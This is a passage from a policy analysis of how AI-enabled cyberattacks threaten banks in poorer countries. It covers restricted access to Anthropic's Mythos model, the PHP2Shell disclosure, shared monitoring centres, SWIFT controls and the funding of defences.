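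Past incidents also support the sceptics. The IMF's April 2024 chapter *Cyber Risk* found that no cyber incident had yet been systemic, though the risk of a firm losing at least $2.5 billion had grown. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) reports that financial firms had suffered nearly a fifth of all incidents, with direct losses of about $12 billion over two decades. That averages roughly $600 million a year worldwide, which global finance can easily absorb. Unreported cases and indirect costs make the true total higher, but probably not high enough to change this.

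Attacks in poorer countries have mostly stayed local, even when they stopped payments. In December 2023, an attack on the central bank of Lesotho, in southern Africa, interrupted the national payment system. In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge, an Indian company that provides technology to small banks. India's payments authority disconnected C-Edge to protect the rest of the payment system, which cut off nearly 300 banks. A source told Reuters that these banks handled only about 0.5 per cent of the country's payments. Service resumed within days. India contained the damage because it could disconnect one supplier without stopping payments elsewhere.

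But a record of separate incidents may be a poor guide to simultaneous ones. If 50 banks each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given month, on average one bank a month will have a breach. If the breaches are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same month is about one in 20 million. If they instead all come through one shared supplier, which has a 2 per cent chance each month of a breach that reaches every customer, the average is still one bank a month, but all 50 would be hit together about once every four years. Until that happened, the banks would have no breaches on record.

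AI could move the real world closer to the second case, because attackers can use agents to try the same flaw against thousands of banks at once. This is the best reason not to take much comfort from the past. But it also applies to rich countries, which have the suppliers whose failure would affect the most banks.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers suppliers to be increasingly the main channel for cyber risk, and small and medium-sized firms to be the weakest link. In the G7 economies, reported incidents at such firms rose more than fourteenfold between early 2021 and early 2025, though better reporting may explain part of the increase. An attacker may therefore be able to get into a large American bank through a weak supplier in the United States, without looking for one in a poor country. The OECD does not dismiss the IMF's concern, however, as it also lists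 growing exposure in fast-digitalising developing regions as a systemic risk.

The clearest examples of operational problems reaching important markets come from financial hubs. Adrian and colleagues mention a failure of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a technical problem at the Bank of England's payment system in 2023, neither of which was an attack. In November 2023, criminals used ransomware against the New York unit of ICBC, China's largest bank. The unit helped other firms settle trades in US government bonds, and Reuters reported that it temporarily owed another bank, BNY Mellon, $9 billion. ICBC put in extra money and the market recovered. The fairly small New York office had briefly owed more than nine times what the hackers tried to take from Bangladesh.

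Attackers' motives also limit the danger. A thief needs banks to keep trusting one another, because stolen dollars are useless if nobody will accept them. An extortionist wants disruption, but usually only enough to make one victim pay. A terrorist group might want to cause a panic, but it would probably get more attention by attacking a stock exchange in London than a bank in Maseru. But criminals do not always control the damage they do, especially if they let an AI agent choose its targets.

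A poor country's weak defences are therefore most likely to threaten global finance if a payment hub also fails. The hackers who broke into Bangladesh's central bank could send payment orders, but only the New York Fed could carry them out. If attackers used 20 weakly defended central banks in one weekend, the outcome would depend mostly on whether a few correspondent banks could quickly block the false orders without also blocking genuine ones. Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely they would be to manage that.

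## How can poorer countries be protected?

Anthropic tried to keep Mythos from criminals in 2026 by giving it only to selected organisations, most of them in rich countries. That also kept it from people defending banks in Lesotho or Bangladesh, while attackers could download open-weight models that improved every few months. FinDev Gateway raised the problem as early as April in its *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for organisations that offer financial services to poor people. It found it unclear whether Project Glasswing, whose partners were mostly large American companies, would give small lenders and mobile-money operators any protection.

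### Who has had access?

The best-documented requests for access to Anthropic's Mythos model come from India, a lower-middle-income country. Manikandan and Gopakumar reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the National Payments Corporation of India was trying to get early access. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, had consulted the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England about the risks and was considering approaching Anthropic directly. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that three payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, also asked for access. One97's chief executive asked when Anthropic would draw up a second list. *India fintechs scramble for access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Anthropic asked in return what One97 would do with the model.

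The second list, in June, covered organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats 14 country names that a person familiar with the matter gave the *Financial Times*. India is the only lower-income economy among the 14, and none is in Africa, though at least two countries were not named. The Reserve Bank of India was apparently still waiting to learn which Indian companies would take part when its deputy governor spoke to reporters, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*.

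No public report names a low-income country's central bank, commercial bank or response team as getting access to Mythos in 2026. Even in South Africa, which is richer than those countries, most firms missed early access, MyBroadband reported.

One reason is how Anthropic chose its partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Only about four African countries have that many inhabitants. This is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but a small country's national payment system could never qualify on those numbers, even if the whole population depended on it.

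Authorities in rich countries had trouble getting access too. The Federal Reserve went without Mythos Preview for at least three months, even though it had called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). But some of the banks it supervises had the model from the start, while those that Lesotho's central bank supervises presumably did not.

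India's officials also seem to have been wary of the tool they were asking for. Kawale and Panda's *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (2026) reported that the RBI had told banks to assess the threat from Mythos by that date. The government wanted Anthropic's models to run on computers in India and was talking to Washington about joining Glasswing, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* reported a ban that is hard to reconcile with the requests for access, unless regulators wanted to control the testing themselves. In August Anthropic partly met the demand for local control by offering Claude with data kept in India, according to Shinde's *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (2026).

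A bank in Nairobi has been able to apply to Anthropic's verification programme since October, but nobody has published figures on how many applicants from lower-income economies have succeeded.

### Access through a trusted body

A central bank or regional agency could hold one supervised account on behalf of many small banks. Its staff would run the model on the banks' software, check the results and send each bank its own list of repairs. Anthropic would then vet one organisation instead of hundreds. Europe offers a precedent. In June Anthropic was about to give Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic could provide free usage, as it did for the first Glasswing partners, but somebody else would have to pay the staff.

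Staffing is the difficult part. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now holds defenders back, rather than finding them. If a regional agency sent a list of 200 flaws to a bank with two engineers, the bank might repair ten and then have to keep the other 190 secret. Access could also disappear, as it did for foreign users in June. Foreign banks responded by looking for other suppliers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*.

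When a bank buys its software, giving the supplier access to the model may be better than giving it to the bank. In May the Indian companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software for weaknesses that Mythos could find, and Infosys was preparing repairs for Finacle, its widely used banking system (Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026)). The supplier does the work once, and every bank that installs the update benefits, in any country. This doesn't protect the custom-made programs that Adrian and colleagues think are common in developing economies, because the small companies that supply them are unlikely to be given access.

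### Early warning and the PHP flaws

Software makers can warn some defenders about a flaw before telling the public. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites, showed how much such warnings can achieve and how easily they go wrong. The flaws, together named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

| When | What happened | Who knew |
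|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, learned of one flaw but did not fix it | A small group of maintainers |
| Earlier in 2026 | Researchers at the security firm Calif built working attacks with some help from AI, and told the Foundation | Calif, the Foundation and, later, suppliers preparing fixes |
| 17 October | Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws | Probably at least one attacker |
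| 21 October | PHP published its fixes, and mass activity began soon afterwards | Everyone |

Accounts differ slightly on the reason for the two-year delay. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that the bugs found in 2024 did not seem exploitable. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the maintainers could not agree on a fix. Both may be true, since it is easy to put off fixing a flaw that nobody can exploit. AI makes such delays more dangerous because a later model may find a way to exploit a bug that experts had judged harmless.

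Suppliers who receive a fix early normally promise to keep it secret until an agreed day, an arrangement called an embargo. Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of open-source software, shipped its fixes before the embargo ended, and its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argues that the reports did not hold up and that the decision was wrong. Amazon's record of 17 October gives Chainguard some support, but it shows only one attempt.

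Attackers can use a released fix to find the flaw it repairs. Once one supplier releases a fix before the agreed day, waiting no longer protects anyone, and everyone else loses their remaining time to prepare. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before the official fixes came out, though it is unclear how many of them followed Chainguard's release.

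A small bank with no early warning would first have had to find out whether it used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that the fix had worked. Many operators spent 21 October doing this, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). PHP released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run outdated versions (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). A bank with one of those servers would probably have had to upgrade PHP first, which can break other programs.

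Many South African organisations still take weeks rather than hours to install updates, according to PwC, a consultancy that sells security services. A bank that took three weeks would have finished on 11 November, 25 days after the first recorded attempt. Early warning could have spared it the first four days of exposure. The other 21 resulted from its own delay in installing the update, and they were more dangerous because attackers everywhere knew about the flaws by then. An inexpensive list of the software each bank runs might have helped this bank more than a place on the embargo list.

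It would also be hard to put every bank on that list. Suppose a software project warns 20 organisations in confidence and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the news. The chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent, and it rises to about 87 per cent if the project warns 200. A safer way to include poorer countries would be to tell every national response team only that an urgent update will arrive at a certain hour, so that banks can have staff on duty. Even this would hint to attackers where to point their AI agents.

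Most websites escaped being hacked. Whittaker describes a wave of mass hacks as largely averted, and SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers. The phrase "ravages servers", from the headline over Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, seems too strong. The case shows how institutions that were slow to install the fixes were exposed. It doesn't show that attackers hacked more of them in poorer countries, because there are no public figures on how quickly different countries installed the fixes.

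### Shared monitoring centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches computer networks for signs of attack. A small bank can rarely afford one that works day and night, but 30 banks can share one. The central bank of Ghana runs a centre that monitors its financial sector in real time and connects directly to several banks, and Kenya has created one for its banks.

The *Regional Mapping Report on Cybersecurity Information-Sharing and Peer Learning Initiative* (2026) from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI) describes both. AFI, a network of central banks and financial regulators, surveyed 32 of its African members, including some from countries above the lower-income group.

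| Finding | Share of the 32 authorities |
|---|---|
| Has its own cyber response team | 53% |
| Has a response team for the whole financial sector | 37% |
| Law protects financial firms that report incidents | 19% |
| Names lack of trust as a barrier to sharing information | 53% |
| Names limited staff or technical capacity as a barrier | 44% |

Lack of trust was the most common complaint, ahead of lack of money or equipment. A bank that reports a break-in may lose customers or be fined, so it keeps quiet, and the next bank gets no warning. Legal protection for honest reporting is therefore one of the cheapest remedies, and it depends more on legislation than on donor funding. Seventy-eight per cent of the authorities preferred a system in which each country keeps its sensitive data and sends only anonymous information to a regional centre. This should be enough to warn others about a new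 tool or a malicious server address.

AFI members have since been advised to create an African centre for financial cybersecurity, with a task team led by the central banks of Ghana and Rwanda. Germany's development ministry is paying for the pilot of the information-sharing scheme. Funding in this field is small. The African Development Bank gave $2 million in 2021 to set up the Africa Cybersecurity Resource Centre, which serves financial institutions, while Anthropic offered its first Glasswing partners free usage worth up to $100 million. Evidence for the centres is also limited. AFI shows that regulators want them, but nobody seems to have measured whether banks connected to Ghana's centre suffer fewer or shorter break-ins than banks elsewhere.

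### Advice from the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF sends specialists who help supervisors write rules, train inspectors and plan tests of banks' defences. It has carried out dozens of cyber missions in Africa in recent years, according to Channel Africa. Its members and outside donors pay for this work. The World Bank has a cybersecurity trust fund that several governments pay into, and it can lend much larger amounts for a country's digital systems.

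Georgieva promised in October that the IMF would continue to offer advice, training and, when necessary, financial support, but did not say how much of each. She wants priorities to depend on how mature a country's defences are, which makes sense because a supervisor with no cyber specialists has little use for a guide to advanced testing.

Repeating the survey of supervisors that the IMF published in 2023 would measure the effect of missions better than counting them. It would show whether supervisors that lacked a specialist cyber unit and received help have since set one up and kept its staff. Keeping staff may be harder, because a trained inspector can usually earn more at a commercial bank. If she moves to a local bank, the country still benefits, but the supervisor has to train someone else.

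### Conditions set by payment networks

After the Bangladesh Bank theft, SWIFT began requiring its users to meet minimum security controls. They must, for example, separate the computers that send payment orders from the rest of the network and require a second proof of identity at login. Each bank attests every year that it complies, and since 2021 someone independent of the team responsible has had to check this. Other banks can ask to see the result, and SWIFT can report a bank that fails to its supervisor.

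The banks pay for this themselves, and the threat of losing business abroad gives them a reason to do it. By the end of 2017, 89 per cent of SWIFT's customers, who sent over 99 per cent of its messages, had attested. This shows that a network can get thousands of banks to respond within two years, although an attestation is weaker evidence than a test. The controls apply mainly to the systems that connect to SWIFT, so a bank could meet them all and still have an unpatched PHP flaw on its website.

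Tighter rules could do harm if small banks could not afford to meet them. A bank that fails to comply may lose its correspondent accounts, which would cut its customers off from foreign trade much as an attack would. Networks could avoid some of this harm by giving poorer banks more time and a cheap standard system that already meets the rules. They could also do more of the checking themselves, by looking for unusual orders like those in the Bangladesh theft, which would require no new equipment at the banks.

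### Emergency money

A central bank loan can keep a bank from failing after an attack interrupts its business. If a three-day shutdown leaves a sound bank $50 million short, the central bank can lend it the money, taking the bank's good loans as collateral, and be repaid once customers calm down. This usually costs little if the bank really is sound, but the central bank has to judge that quickly, perhaps while the bank's records are locked or in doubt.

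This works best in local currency, which a central bank can create. To supply dollars, it needs reserves or a lender. The Federal Reserve lends overnight to approved foreign central banks against US government bonds, but many poor countries hold few such bonds. The IMF can make emergency loans without a full programme of reforms, usually on cheap terms for the poorest members, but approval normally takes weeks. In a cyberattack, unlike an ordinary crisis, hackers may control the central bank's payment system, so the lender can't be sure who is asking for the money or where it will go. At almost no cost, the two sides could agree in advance on a way to confirm requests, such as named officials and a separate telephone line.

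### Does restriction hold poorer countries back?

In his reply to Chan, Qi Haotian argues that measures focused narrowly on restriction may widen the technological gap between countries and make it harder for late developers to enter the field. He would prioritize stronger institutions and technical safeguards over broad limits on the spread of AI. He writes that cooperation between Washington and Beijing should contribute to "global capacity-building, not technological exclusion". As a partial model, he points to public health, where networks of laboratories, governments and companies warn each other about outbreaks.

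China's offer fits this argument. Its companies publish strong models that anyone can run, and Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships in July with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. A bank in a partner country can search its own code with a Chinese model without showing that code to a foreign company or waiting for a place on Anthropic's list, and the US government cannot switch the model off. China might still keep future models within its borders, as it was considering in 2026, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

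But local criminals get the same model on the same day. They will often gain more from it at first, because they need to find only one weakness in a bank's systems, while the bank needs engineers to fix them all. Attackers using ARTEX already favoured Chinese models. Qi himself accepts that even small groups could use AI to cause disproportionate disruption in countries with weak enforcement, and that the effects could cross borders.

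Neither side of this argument has a good answer for a country left out of the restricted stage. If only defenders in rich countries have a new model for five months, defenders elsewhere get no head start on attackers, though they do benefit from repairs to shared software. If there is no delay, no defenders get a head start. The best arrangement for a lower-income economy would be a restricted period in which its own central bank, response team and main software suppliers were among the first users. Supporters of restriction could accept this without publishing model weights, and it would address much of Qi's complaint.

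### Why richer countries might pay, and why they might not

An IMF report on Africa argues that governments should treat cybersecurity as a public good, according to Channel Africa. Economists use that term for something that benefits people who did not pay for it. If a monitoring centre in Accra recognises a new attack tool, a bank in London can block it the next day. Richer countries also gain when thieves can send false payment orders through fewer banks.

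Suppose a regional centre costs $10 million a year. It saves the countries it serves $6 million in losses and each of ten richer countries $1 million. The total benefit is $16 million, so the centre is worth building. But the region will not spend $10 million to save $6 million, and no single rich country will cover the remaining $4 million to save $1 million. If all ten split the gap equally, each would pay $400,000 to save $1 million. But each would gain more if the other nine paid, so the centre may never open.

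The gain to richer countries is also uncertain, because most known attacks on poorer countries' banks have stayed local. A German finance minister could reasonably ask whether the money would protect Germany better if it went to German suppliers. Aid budgets are also under pressure. The United States closed its development agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain is cutting aid to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. Programmes that depend on a single donor, like the African pilot that Germany supports, could end if that donor's next budget cuts their funding.

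Paying for shared software avoids part of this problem because a government that does so also protects its own banks. The PHP Foundation called its two-year delay a structural failure and, as Constantin reports, asked the companies that run on PHP to fund its security work. A repair to PHP costs the same however many banks install it, and a bank in Dhaka can download it for free, but the bank needs somebody to install it.
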